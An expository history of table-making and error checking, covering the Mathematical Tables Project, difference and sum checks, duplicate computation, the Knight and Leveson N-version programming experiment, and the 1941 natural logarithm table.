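Many scientists thought relief workers could not do scientific work. Grier describes a member of the National Academy of Sciences who argued, as a syllogism, that mathematicians are successful people and the poor evidently are not, so the poor are not scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, and guessed that the wages of 450 workers might support about 30 mathematics students.

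The syllogism holds only if a good mathematician will always find suitable work. Blanch, the project's mathematical head, was a counterexample, since she had a doctorate but had been keeping the books of a hat store. The argument also doesn't fit how the project was organized. The people who added needed only to add correctly, not to be scientists, and the project had twelve mathematicians for the rest of the work.

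The fellowship proposal is more reasonable. Training thirty mathematicians might well have done more for mathematics than producing the tables. But the WPA's money was for people without jobs, and the proposal would have taken wages from fifteen workers for every student it supported.

The project's published tables are the best evidence against the doubts about quality. NSA says readers found few errors in them, if any, but gives no count. Rankin and NIST also describe the results as highly accurate. The sixteen books of 1939 to 1942 are stronger evidence of what the original workforce could do than the later volumes, because they appeared while the WPA was still running the project with relief labor. The later volumes came from a smaller staff under different management.

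In 1943, the Bureau and the wartime research office paid to continue the project rather than let it close with the WPA. But they kept a reduced staff, which suggests that they valued the organization and its mathematicians more than the large body of adders. The mathematician John von Neumann also singled out the mathematical staff, arguing that they would be hard to replace. He used the project to test linear programming, a new method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources. Two physicists, Hans Bethe of Cornell and Philip Morse of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the project problems to solve and recommended it to colleagues.

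The project's good tables did little for its reputation with other scientists. Mathematicians left Blanch's letters unanswered and ignored her requests to review the project's methods. NIST says respect grew after Cornelius Lanczos, a mathematician and physicist and former assistant to Einstein, joined the planning committee. His arrival had not made the computers more accurate, so the scientists seem to have been judging the project largely by who was willing to be seen working for it.

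Grier adds that visitors studied Blanch's methods, set up similar offices back home and never credited the project. He also calls the project the progenitor of the computing office at Langley, but Langley had started its women's pool in 1935, three years before the New York project existed. Langley therefore did not get the idea of a computing office from Blanch, though it may have borrowed methods later.

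The project's influence can be traced through the people it trained. Two of its veterans, Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), which Grier believes has probably sold more copies than any other mathematics book. Many of the handbook's contributors had trained at the project, where they worked among the human computers and attended lunchtime seminars.

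## Finding errors with differences and sums

Most of Gertrude Blanch's computers could not tell when a value looked absurd, so the Mathematical Tables Project needed checks that relied only on the numbers. Blanch had her computers take differences of the finished entries and look for a jump. Grier says she used this old table-making test because people who calculated the same value by the same method tended to make the same mistakes.

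### Where errors come from

A planner may choose the wrong formula or supply a wrong constant. A computer may add incorrectly or miscopy a number onto the next sheet. The compositor, who sets the type, may pick up the wrong digit. A tired checker can pass a wrong number or change a correct one, and Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's engines, also lists verification and proofreading among the stages at which errors could enter.

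| Error | Example | Checks that can find it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula, constant or starting value | Moore's treating 1800 as a leap year | Recalculating some entries by another method | A second computer with the same instructions |
| Wrong arithmetic | A forgotten carry | Differences, sums, identities | Proofreading against the manuscript |
| Wrong copying | 343 written as 334 | Differences, comparison with the original | Sums of the copied numbers alone |
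| Wrong typesetting | Vlacq's 85868 for 85468 | Proofreading, differences of the printed values | Any check finished before printing |

A calculation can contain planning errors even when its arithmetic is correct. H. T. Davis, who set up a statistical laboratory at Indiana University in 1927, had his computers work out an optical interference problem for a physicist. According to *The Origins of Statistical Computing* (Grier, 2006), Davis then realized that they had used the wrong input values, and he persuaded the physicist to repeat the experiment with those values.

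The number of errors in printed tables is hard to estimate. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who was promoting Babbage's engine, said that the publishers of 40 volumes had acknowledged more than 3,700 errors, or about 93 per volume. Swade objects that Lardner ignored how much tables improved as people used them and reported mistakes. Lardner's count also makes careful publishers look worse, since a table that nobody had checked would have had no acknowledged errors.

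### The difference test

The third differences of the cubes are always 6, so the fourth differences are always 0. Suppose a computer copies 343, the cube of 7, as 334. In the table below, each second and fourth difference is beside the entry at its center.

| Number | Entry | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Fourth difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 18 | | |
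| 4 | 64 | 37 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 30 | 6 | −9 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 27 | −3 | 36 |
| 7 | 334 | 118 | 60 | 33 | −54 |
| 8 | 512 | 178 | 39 | −21 | 36 |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | 54 | 15 | −9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 271 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 1,331 | 331 | 66 | 6 | |
| 12 | 1,728 | 397 | | | |

The wrong entry, 334, affects two first differences, because the computer subtracts the previous entry from it and then subtracts it from the next entry. If the entry is wrong by e, those two differences are wrong by e and −e. Three second differences are then wrong by e, −2e and e, four third differences by e, −3e, 3e and −e, and five fourth differences by e, −4e, 6e, −4e and e. Since the correct fourth differences are all 0, the last column contains only these errors.

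The largest fourth difference, −54, is beside 7, so the cube of 7 is the wrong entry. Dividing −54 by 6 gives e = −9, so the entry is 9 too small and should be 343. An error of 9 also suggests that two neighboring digits were swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of 9.

The multipliers 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 are the binomial coefficients, which also appear in the expansion of (a − b)⁴. For sixth differences they are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, so an error of one unit changes the middle difference by 20.

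Logarithms have no constant differences, but their higher differences shrink until only rounding error is left. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences*, introduces an error into a five-place table by writing log 19 as 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. In units of the fifth decimal place, this changes three of the fifth differences from 0, 2 and 1 to −180, 182 and −89. Ignoring signs, the error is multiplied by 10, 10 and 5 in these three differences. Miller therefore adds 180, 182 and 89 to get 451, divides by 25, the sum of the multipliers, and finds that the entry is 18 units too small.

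This test would have exposed the misprint in Vlacq's 1628 table without a second table for comparison. The wrong digit made the logarithm of 52943 too large by 400 units in the tenth place. Second differences there should be within a few units of zero, but the misprint produces three consecutive ones near 400, −800 and 400. The test could no longer detect the error once a table-maker had shortened the entry to seven places, because the entry was then wrong by 0.53 of a unit in the seventh place, and even a correctly rounded entry can be wrong by 0.5.

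### What the test misses

Even in a correct table, rounding makes the differences irregular, because each entry can be off by up to half a unit in the last place. In the worst case, the errors alternate between +½ and −½ down the column, and the nth differences are wrong by 2ⁿ⁻¹ units, which is 8 for the fourth and 32 for the sixth. A mistake of one unit in a single entry changes the fourth differences by at most 6 units and the sixth by at most 20, so rounding can mask it.

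Miller also calculates the largest error that could escape detection if rounding in the neighboring entries hid it as much as possible. It is 2.17 units for fourth differences, 2.70 for sixth and 3.56 for tenth. Higher differences make it harder to be certain about small errors because the worst-case effect of rounding doubles at every step, while the effect of a mistake grows a little more slowly. A checker therefore takes differences only until the function's own differences become negligible.

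Such unlucky runs of rounding are rare, so Leslie Comrie, the former head of the British *Nautical Almanac* office, used stricter limits. From long experience he chose 6 units for fourth differences and 22 for sixth. Rounding pushes about one difference in a hundred past these limits, which means about 500 false alarms in a table of 50,000 entries. Miller recommends settling each one by looking at the extra decimals in the original calculation. Someone checking a printed book does not have those decimals and has to recalculate the values. For a difficult function, Miller says, this may be too much work, and the checker may have to accept the looser limits.

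Errors that vary smoothly along the table are a more serious problem. If a planner supplies a constant that makes every logarithm 1 percent too large, every difference is also 1 percent too large, and the differences contain no jump.

A wrong starting difference can be just as hard to see. In the earlier example of extending a table of cubes, one wrong second difference at the start made four of the next five cubes wrong. Yet the third differences of those five entries are all 6, as they should be. The computer built the entries by adding regular differences, so subtracting only recovers those differences. A planner has to compare the end of the run with an exact value from a separate calculation to find this mistake.

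A slip in the addition on the way down does show up, but in a different pattern. It makes every later entry wrong by the same amount, e, so the fourth differences are wrong by e, −3e, 3e and −e. Miller also warns that a person taking differences on a calculating machine may enter a correct value wrongly, which makes the table entry look wrong. He concludes that a fully satisfactory check should use a different method from the original calculation, as well as fresh arithmetic.

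### Sums

Statistical work rarely produces a smooth column of numbers, so its computers relied more on sums. Gruenberger (1952), in *Computing Manual*, a textbook for punched-card operators, includes this table of counts. The totals follow from his instructions:

| | A | B | C | D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 187 |
| Row 2 | 35 | 75 | 75 | 20 | 205 |
| Row 3 | 31 | 70 | 81 | 9 | 191 |
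| Row 4 | 21 | 63 | 81 | 19 | 184 |
| Column total | 114 | 288 | 307 | 58 | 767 |

The row totals and the column totals must both add up to 767. If a computer writes 195 instead of 205 for the second row, the row totals add up to 757 and no longer match. This check adds very little work, because the statistician needs all these totals anyway. Finding them takes 27 additions, and adding up the grand total a second way takes three more.

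Row and column totals can agree even when a number has been copied incorrectly. If someone copies one of the 75s in the second row as 57, the row totals and the column totals both add up to 749. The sum catches the mistake only if the computer compares it with a total from the original document. Gruenberger therefore has the operator verify the copied data before starting to calculate, either by using a verifying machine, punching the cards again and comparing the two sets, or printing them and reading them back against the source.

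The computer can also check the first differences by adding them up, since their sum must equal the last entry minus the first. In the table of cubes they add up to 1,720, which is 1,728 − 8, even though one of the cubes is wrong. The wrong entry cancels out because the computer subtracts it once and subtracts from it once. The sum therefore checks the subtractions but not the entries.

### Identities and zero checks

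Many functions satisfy an identity, an equation that holds for every value. For sines and cosines, sin²x + cos²x = 1. A five-place table gives sin 30° as 0.50000 and cos 30° as 0.86603. Their squares add up to 1.00001, which differs from 1 only because of rounding. If a computer swaps two digits and writes the cosine as 0.86630, the total is 1.00048.

Checking that sin² + cos² = 1 can find a smooth error that leaves no jump in the differences. If a bad constant makes every sine and cosine 1 percent too large, the squares add up to about 1.02 all the way down the table. But the check is poor at finding errors in small numbers. Writing sin 1° as 0.01754 instead of 0.01745 changes the total by only 0.000003, less than the normal effect of rounding. The check also fails if the computer looks up the wrong angle, because the sine and cosine of 31° satisfy the identity even when they are entered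 beside 30°.

Checking entries with an identity took a lot of work in an office like Blanch's, where even the workers who were best at multiplication mostly worked with single digits. Squaring two five-digit numbers takes ten single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, while checking an entry with fourth differences takes four subtractions. It would therefore have made sense to use the identity on a sample of entries and the differences on all of them.

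Mary Clem, a computer at Iowa State's statistical laboratory, devised what she called "zero checks", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*. She had only a high school education. Grier says she came to the laboratory as a clerk from the Economics Department, stayed for 50 years, and became its lead human computer. The group solved the equations for regression, a method of fitting a formula to data. They used desk calculators because the laboratory's punched-card machines of the 1920s could prepare the equations but were very awkward at solving them.

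The Monitor does not describe Clem's procedure. The name suggests a calculation that comes out to zero when the work is right, as many statistical calculations do. For example, the measurements 3, 5 and 10 have an average of 6 and differ from it by −3, −1 and 4, which add up to 0. A computer who gets any other sum has made a mistake, and can tell this without knowing what the measurements mean.

Like the row and column totals, this check can miss a number that was copied wrongly. If someone copies the 10 as 1, the average becomes 3, the measurements differ from it by 0, 2 and −2, and the differences still add up to 0. But the check does let the computer find an arithmetic mistake before using the result in the next step, which matters in regression because each step of solving the equations depends on the one before.

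### Taking differences by machine

The difference test adds relatively little work only when the entries are hard to calculate. De Prony's computer Louis Saget claimed to calculate 200 logarithms a day, which took him about 1,000 additions and subtractions. Taking the fourth differences of those 200 entries would have required about 800 more, so checking his day's work would have taken most of another day. If each entry had needed several long multiplications instead, four subtractions per entry would have added little work.

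Machines reduced the work of subtraction. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* lists a 1933 article in which Comrie reported that the National Accounting Machine Company had unintentionally built a Babbage difference engine when it designed a machine for bookkeeping. Milton Abramowitz, of the Project's New York office, later came across Comrie's method for taking high-order differences on this machine. He asked a colleague, Everett Yowell, to find a way to do the same on an IBM accounting machine, which read numbers from punched cards, added them and printed totals. Yowell wired a control panel for this in the summer of 1947.

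Blanch presented the method at an IBM conference in August 1948. Her talk had depended on blackboard diagrams and slides, so for the printed version in Grosch's *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950), she replaced most of it with Yowell's description of the wiring. The machine took sixth differences directly, without printing the five columns in between. It stored the last entry and its latest five differences, and added them to predict the next entry. It then subtracted the prediction from the value on the next card to get the sixth difference.

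The cubes, which need fewer columns, show why this works. The cube of 6 is 216, and its latest first, second and third differences are 91, 30 and 6. These four numbers add up to 343, the correct cube of 7. If the next card reads 334, subtracting 343 from it gives −9, the first of the five disturbed fourth differences in the table above.

The accounting machine could perform one round of transfers for each card that passed through it, and each sixth difference took eight rounds. The operator therefore put seven blank cards behind every card with a value on it. The blanks came out unmarked and could be reused in the next batch. Paul Herget, an astronomer in the audience, pointed out that after a single error in the machine's card count, every later set of eight rounds would start on the wrong card. He suggested using a hole punched in each value card to start the set.

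Abramowitz told the conference that the method was about four times as fast as taking differences on a bookkeeping machine, not counting the time to punch the cards. Punching could take a long time. When Comrie used punched cards to calculate the moon's position, his office had to punch 20 million holes in half a million cards, and began six months before the machines arrived. Punching cards just to check a table could easily have used up the time saved, but if an office had already punched them for the calculation, the check required little more than running the machine.

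Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a faster machine at the same conference. It produced 1,500 differences an hour, so a table of 50,000 entries would have taken about 33 hours. It also rebuilt each entry from its differences, and a second machine printed an asterisk wherever the rebuilt entry did not match the original. Like the sum of the first differences, this caught mistakes in the checking, not in the table.

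Verzuh's printed sample, as Grosch reproduces it, has 19 entries with two errors that he calls "quite evident", and it appears to contain a third. The larger of the two is about 1,012 units. After its effect is subtracted, the nearby fourth differences still include the run 5, −22, 35, −25, 8, which is very close to 6, −24, 36, −24, 6, the pattern for an error of 6 units two entries further down. A checker who corrected only the obvious errors would have left this one in the table. Miller recommends removing the large errors first and then checking the remaining differences again.

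### Checking the printed page

A value that passed these checks could still be misprinted. Babbage had wanted his engine to make the printing molds as well as calculate, so that nobody would set the type by hand. By 1948 Abramowitz's office was using a typewriter controlled by punched cards, and the typewriter had made one mistake in 35,000 ten-digit numbers. Even at that low rate, a table of 50,000 such numbers would have one or two wrong entries. Someone therefore had to check the typed manuscript by hand, proofread it, or punch a new set of cards from it to compare with the original set.

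Abramowitz wanted a machine that could read the typed page. The astronomer Wallace Eckert agreed that the value of a good table might justify one, but he thought it was comparatively cheap to proofread by punching the numbers again from the published page. He said the printing could be bad even when the plates were perfect, so people should go through at least one printed copy of the tables.

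## Why calculating everything twice was not enough

An office can check a table by having two people calculate every value and compare their answers, instead of searching the finished table for jumps in its differences. Nevil Maskelyne used this method for the British *Nautical Almanac*. *Tabulating the heavens* (Croarken, 2003) describes the small network of computers who prepared the almanac's tables between 1765 and 1809. The almanac listed the moon's angular distance from the sun and certain stars, which a navigator could compare with a measured angle to find the ship's longitude. The tables cut the navigator's calculation from four hours to 30 minutes, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*.

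### Two computers and a comparer

Maskelyne hired two computers for the first six months of each year's almanac and two more for the second six. A fifth person, the comparer, checked their results and corrected the mistakes. The computers worked at home, far from one another.

John Edwards, a preacher and amateur astronomer, joined in 1773 and earned six pounds and five shillings for each month's tables. He died in 1784 after inhaling arsenic fumes while making a telescope mirror. His widow, Mary, had two daughters to support and worked as a computer for decades. At Edwards's rate, calculating a year of tables twice cost £150, and Maskelyne also had to pay the comparer.

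Distance made it harder for the computers to share answers, but it also kept Maskelyne from watching them work. Two of them reportedly copied from each other until someone noticed. The almanac paid for two calculations of each copied value but got only one. The comparer would find that the two sheets agreed even where the copied value was wrong, so the work looked more accurate than it was.

### Why honest computers agree on wrong answers

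In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel compared two sets of astronomical calculations that two computers had made separately. They found so many disagreements that Babbage wished aloud that steam had done the work. Swade accepts the story but notes that Babbage told it at least three times and gave himself more credit each time. Each disagreement led the two men to a mistake, but the comparison could not reveal any value that both computers had got wrong in the same way.

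One cause of such shared errors was that both computers worked from the same faulty tables. Comparing their results could catch a slip in the arithmetic, but not an error in those tables. In his 1822 letter to Davy, Babbage described a friend's copy of the French Board of Longitude's tables of the sun and moon. The friend had corrected more than five hundred errors in it, and the two of them noticed another as they leafed through it. Babbage called these errors especially dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". The *Nautical Almanac* had this problem too. After Maskelyne's death, critics counted 58 errors in the volume for 1818 and complained that the computers were using inaccurate tables of the sun.

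Shared instructions have the same effect. In the earlier worksheet for 4a − 3b − c, the correct answer was −225. If the planner had marked the 1,038 black instead of red, the adders would have combined it with the 868 and written 1,906 in black. The subtraction group would then have taken away 55 to get 1,851, even if ten people had carefully repeated the calculation.

Gertrude Blanch relied on the difference test because she had learned early that calculating every number two or three times did not remove shared errors. Grier says applied mathematicians already considered it a truism that a common technique leads to common mistakes. He gives no counts from the project, so it is impossible to say how many of the shared errors came from the worksheets and how many from steps that people tend to get wrong on their own.

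### How much a second computer helps

Suppose each computer gets a value wrong with probability p, and there are k equally likely wrong values. Two computers working independently both get it wrong with probability p², and their wrong values then match with probability 1/k. A wrong value therefore passes the comparison with probability p²/k.

Suppose the shared method, source or instructions also lead everyone to the same wrong answer with probability c. Comparing the results misses these errors, so the total probability of an undetected error becomes roughly p²/k + c. Adding more computers who use the same method reduces only the first term.

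If p is 1 percent, k is 10 and c is 0.1 percent, independent errors go undetected in 0.001 percent of values and shared errors in 0.1 percent, a hundred times as many. The next table applies these invented figures to 50,000 values.

| Arrangement | Expected wrong values left in the table |
|---|---|
| One computer | 550 |
| Two computers, same method | 50.5 |
| Three computers, same method | 50.0 |
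| Two computers, one copying half the values | 300 |
| Two computers, methods with no shared errors | 0.6 |

A second computer is worth having because comparing the two sets of results removes about 500 errors, although the comparer has to settle about 1,000 disagreements. A third computer costs as much as the second but removes, on average, only half an error.

Real mistakes are less evenly spread than the model assumes. Suppose one value in ten is hard, and computers get the hard values wrong 9 percent of the time and the others only 0.1 percent of the time. The average is still about 1 percent, but two independent computers are both wrong about eight times as often as they would be if mistakes were evenly spread, because their mistakes fall on the same hard values. If each hard value also has one tempting wrong answer, k is effectively 1, and 0.08 percent of values are wrong but go undetected.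 That is nearly as many as the 0.1 percent from shared errors, although these computers share no misprinted table or faulty worksheet.

### Different methods as well as different people

In his 1834 article promoting Babbage's engine, Dionysius Lardner recommended that separate computers repeat each calculation. He thought this check would be more decisive if they also used different methods.

Edward Sang, who had traced Vlacq's misprint, put this into practice when he calculated the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 10,000 to 28 decimal places. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, published by the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1875, explains that he calculated the logarithm of each prime in two independent ways, by connecting the prime with two different sets of other primes. Beside each prime he gave the page of the record that showed the calculation, and two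 further volumes contained every step.

The prime 103 illustrates the idea, though the example is not Sang's. One computer finds its logarithm from the neighboring numbers 102 and 104, as de Prony's calculators did, using the logarithms of 2, 3, 13 and 17. Another starts with 309, which is 3 times 103, and works from 308 and 310, using the logarithms of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 31. Both get 2.012837.

If the office has a wrong logarithm for 13, only the computer working from 102 and 104 is affected, so the results disagree. Even a wrong logarithm for 3, which both computers use, makes the results disagree. If that logarithm is 10 units too large, the result from 102 and 104 is 5 units too large, while the result from 308 and 310 is 10 units too small, because that computer subtracts the logarithm of 3 at the end.

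De Prony's duplicate computation was a weaker check because the computers who produced the two sets of results all got their starting values and differences from the calculators. If both sets began from the same wrong difference, such as the 67 in the earlier table of cubes, they would agree all the way down the page.

Babbage planned to check each page from his engine by comparing its last number with one calculated in advance. If they disagreed, he thought it was hardly worth looking for the cause, because the engine could recalculate the whole page in a few hours. Recalculating would correct an occasional slip in the machinery, but if the operator had set a wrong starting number, the engine would reproduce the same wrong page.

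Using a second method also means that someone has to choose another formula, prepare new worksheets and find sources that do not repeat the errors of the first ones. This was a lot of work for an office like Blanch's, which had hundreds of adders but only a dozen mathematicians. The difference test gave her a different kind of check that did not require a second method for every function.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

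No table-making office seems to have measured how often two of its computers made the same mistake. The best controlled test of whether errors are independent came from software, where engineers had revived duplicate computation under the name N-version programming. Several people each write a program from the same specification, and a machine runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The publisher of *Mathematics at the Meridian*, a history of mathematics at Greenwich, presents Maskelyne's organization as a forerunner of safety-critical systems that work this way.

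The idea appealed to engineers because duplicated hardware had worked well. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper on a later NASA experiment, points out that physical parts wear out independently, but that design mistakes are not necessarily independent. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

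In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

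The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but let them use any reference books. They answered questions by email to avoid giving one student a hint in conversation. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already passed through several million tests, or when the program hit an error such as trying to take the square root of a negative number.

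The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such cases would have been about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

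Some of the faults were ordinary slips. One student typed y[i] where the program needed y[j], much as a human computer might copy from the wrong row, and the program failed 1,297 times. Faults that several students shared tended to be misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the machine rounds. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student remembered only one case.

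About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers had analyzed so far occurred at both universities. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. These findings fit the model with a few hard values better than they fit copying or a local teaching habit. Knight and Leveson left the explanation open. Alternatively, compilers and tests may remove the individual slips and leave the common misunderstandings behind.

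### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested careless programming. They said that the student programmers had no common development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study of six programs had found 82 faults before the acceptance tests, with only one identical pair among them.

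Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) went on to examine such cases, some of them in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The six-program study did not test for statistical independence, so it could not contradict a result about independence.

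The NASA experiment is stronger evidence than either side's remarks about the other's programmers. Four universities produced 20 programs, using a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to the one their critics preferred. John Kelly, one of those critics, took part in the analysis, which again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. One of them, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is reasonable for a missile defense system, which has to decide immediately. But a comparer at the *Nautical Almanac* could stop at a disagreement and recalculate, so only matching wrong values would get into print. Because the 1,255 shared failures include cases where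 programs gave different wrong answers, the experiment probably overstates how often two human computers would have given a comparer the same wrong value.

Repetition still improved reliability in the experiment. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, while the average group of three had a majority failing about 40 times, so voting made the system roughly 18 times as reliable. An engineer who assumed independent failures at the same rates would have expected about one majority failure in a million, an improvement of several hundred times.

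Knight and Leveson warned that their figures applied to one small problem and might not extend to others. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. The question has become practical again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

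### Babbage's claim about untrained workers

Knight and Leveson's most experienced real-time programmer still wrote a program with several faults that other students' programs also contained. Babbage went further in his version of a claim by de Prony, writing that workers who knew only addition and subtraction were usually more accurate than those who knew more mathematics.

A plausible reason is that someone who knows only how to add has little choice but to follow the worksheet row by row, while a better-educated person may get bored, skip a step or change a number that looks odd.

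But the evidence is thin, because neither man supported the claim with counts of errors. When Babbage described the same workers to Davy in 1822, he wrote that few of them knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, but he did not compare their accuracy. If Roegel is right that there were only 20 or 25 computers, only a handful had more training, and one careless person among them could have decided the comparison. De Prony may also have noticed that people with little training produced most of the error-free sheets simply because they produced most of the sheets.

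The recalculation that Peaucelle describes is another reason to doubt that the office's beginners were unusually accurate, because the first version had so many errors. However, it doesn't show that the geographers who took part were better at adding.

Even if Babbage was right, his claim was about the computers' own slips, not errors in the starting values they received. Someone who understands logarithms has at least a chance of noticing a wrong starting value. In the model, cutting each computer's error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would leave the comparer with about 500 fewer disagreements in a table of 50,000 values, but the 50 shared errors would remain.

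## One table from plan to print: the natural logarithms of 1941

The Mathematical Tables Project published a four-volume table of natural logarithms in 1941. The earlier examples used common logarithms, in which the logarithm of 10 is 1. Natural logarithms, written ln, are about 2.302585 times as large and appear in formulas for growth and decay.

The first two volumes list the natural logarithm of every whole number below 100,000, to sixteen decimal places. The other two cover decimals from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.0001. These took little extra work, because dividing a number by 10,000 lowers its logarithm by 4 ln 10. The logarithm of 0.2805, for example, is the logarithm of 2,805 minus 4 ln 10. The office therefore had to find about 100,000 logarithms instead of 200,000. In his reconstruction of the table, Roegel describes how the office found them.

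### Wolfram's starting values

The planners began with a table that Johann Karl Schulze had published in Berlin in 1778. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, had spent six years calculating its natural logarithms to 48 decimal places. The table covered every whole number up to 2,200, then the primes and some composite numbers up to 10,009. Illness kept Wolfram from finishing six values, but he supplied them later. Archibald (1950), in *New information concerning Isaac Wolfram's life and calculations*, notes that another calculator, Barzellini, got the same six results.

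Wolfram could often calculate the logarithm of a prime in more than one way. For example, 7 × 3343 is 23,401, which is one more than 23,400, a number with only small prime factors. A short series gives the difference between ln 23,400 and ln 23,401. Adding that difference to ln 23,400 and subtracting ln 7 gives ln 3343. He could also start from 13 × 61 × 3343, which is one less than 2,651,000. Sang worked in much the same way a century later.

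The project used Wolfram's table as reprinted by Vega in *Thesaurus Logarithmorum Completus* (1794). Vega, who taught mathematics in the Austrian artillery, claimed on the title page to have removed very many errors from Vlacq's logarithms. Wolfram's logarithms, which Vega added to the book, still contained errors.

### A formula for the primes

Calculating the logarithm of a composite number needed only addition, as in de Prony's office, because ln AB = ln A + ln B. There are 81,629 composite numbers between 10,010 and 99,999, so addition alone produced more than four-fifths of the table. The other 8,361 numbers in that range are primes, whose logarithms can't be found by adding those of smaller factors.

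For a prime n, the planners used the same formula as de Prony's calculators, without the factor M that converts the result to a common logarithm. To derive it, start from the numbers on either side of n. Their product, (n − 1)(n + 1), is n² − 1, which is only slightly less than n². Therefore:

2 ln n = ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1) + ln[n²/(n² − 1)]

Halving this makes ln n the average of its two neighbors' logarithms plus a small correction, ½ ln[n²/(n² − 1)]. To calculate the correction, let x = 1/(2n² − 1). Then (1 + x)/(1 − x) = 2n²/(2n² − 2) = n²/(n² − 1). The logarithms of 1 + x and 1 − x have well-known series:

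ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

ln(1 − x) = −x − x²/2 − x³/3 − …

Subtracting the second series from the first cancels the even powers, and halving what remains gives x + x³/3 + x⁵/5 + …. The full formula is therefore:

ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)]/2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/[3(2n² − 1)³] + …

For primes just above 10,009, the term after 1/(2n² − 1) is about 4 in the 26th decimal place. The project worked to 20 places, so the planners could leave it out.

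### Working out ln 10037

The prime 10037 lies between 10036 and 10038, which both have small factors. The logarithms below come from Roegel's recomputed copy of the first volume.

| Step | Calculation | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor the neighbors | 10036 = 2 × 2 × 13 × 193; 10038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239 | | A planner or a table of factors |
| Find ln 10036 | 0.6931471805599453 + 0.6931471805599453 + 2.5649493574615367 + 5.2626901889048856 | 9.2139339074863129 | Addition |
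| Find ln 10038 | 0.6931471805599453 + 1.0986122886681097 + 1.9459101490553133 + 5.4764635519315107 | 9.2141331702148790 | Addition |
| Average them | Half of 18.4280670777011919 | 9.21403353885059595 | Addition and halving |
| Find the correction | 1 ÷ 201,482,737 | 0.00000000496320437 | A planner or a calculating machine |
| Add the correction | 9.21403353885059595 + 0.00000000496320437 | 9.21403354381380032 | Addition |

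Rounded to sixteen places, ln 10037 is 9.2140335438138003, as in the published table.

Most of this work suited the groups on Blanch's floor. Even the halving needed only single-digit multiplication, since a computer could multiply by 5 and move the decimal point one place to the left. Computers could easily look up the factors in a British table of 1935, which listed them for every number below 100,000.

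The division was harder. The planners could have avoided doing it 8,361 times by calculating the correction at intervals and having computers fill the gaps using differences, since the correction changes smoothly from one number to the next. Roegel does not say whether the planners did this or used their few machines.

Sixteen-place logarithms happen to give the right answer here, but they would not always. Each can be wrong by half a unit in the last place, and these errors add up. For 65,536, which is 2^16, the total error could reach 8 units. At 20 places, an error of 8 units is less than a thousandth of a unit in the sixteenth place.

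### How one wrong logarithm spreads

If the office had started with a value of ln 193 that was 10 units too large in the sixteenth place, the same error would have entered the logarithms of all 518 multiples of 193 below 100,000. It would have made ln 10036 too large by 10 units and ln 10037 too large by 5, because the formula halves a neighbor's error. An error in ln 2 would have affected far more entries, including every even number and every prime above 10,009, since those primes all have even neighbors.

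The logarithms of some primes also depended on those of other primes. Computers needed ln 20122 to find ln 20123, and 20122 is twice the prime 10061. They therefore had to finish ln 10061 first, and any mistake in it would pass into ln 20123 at half its size.

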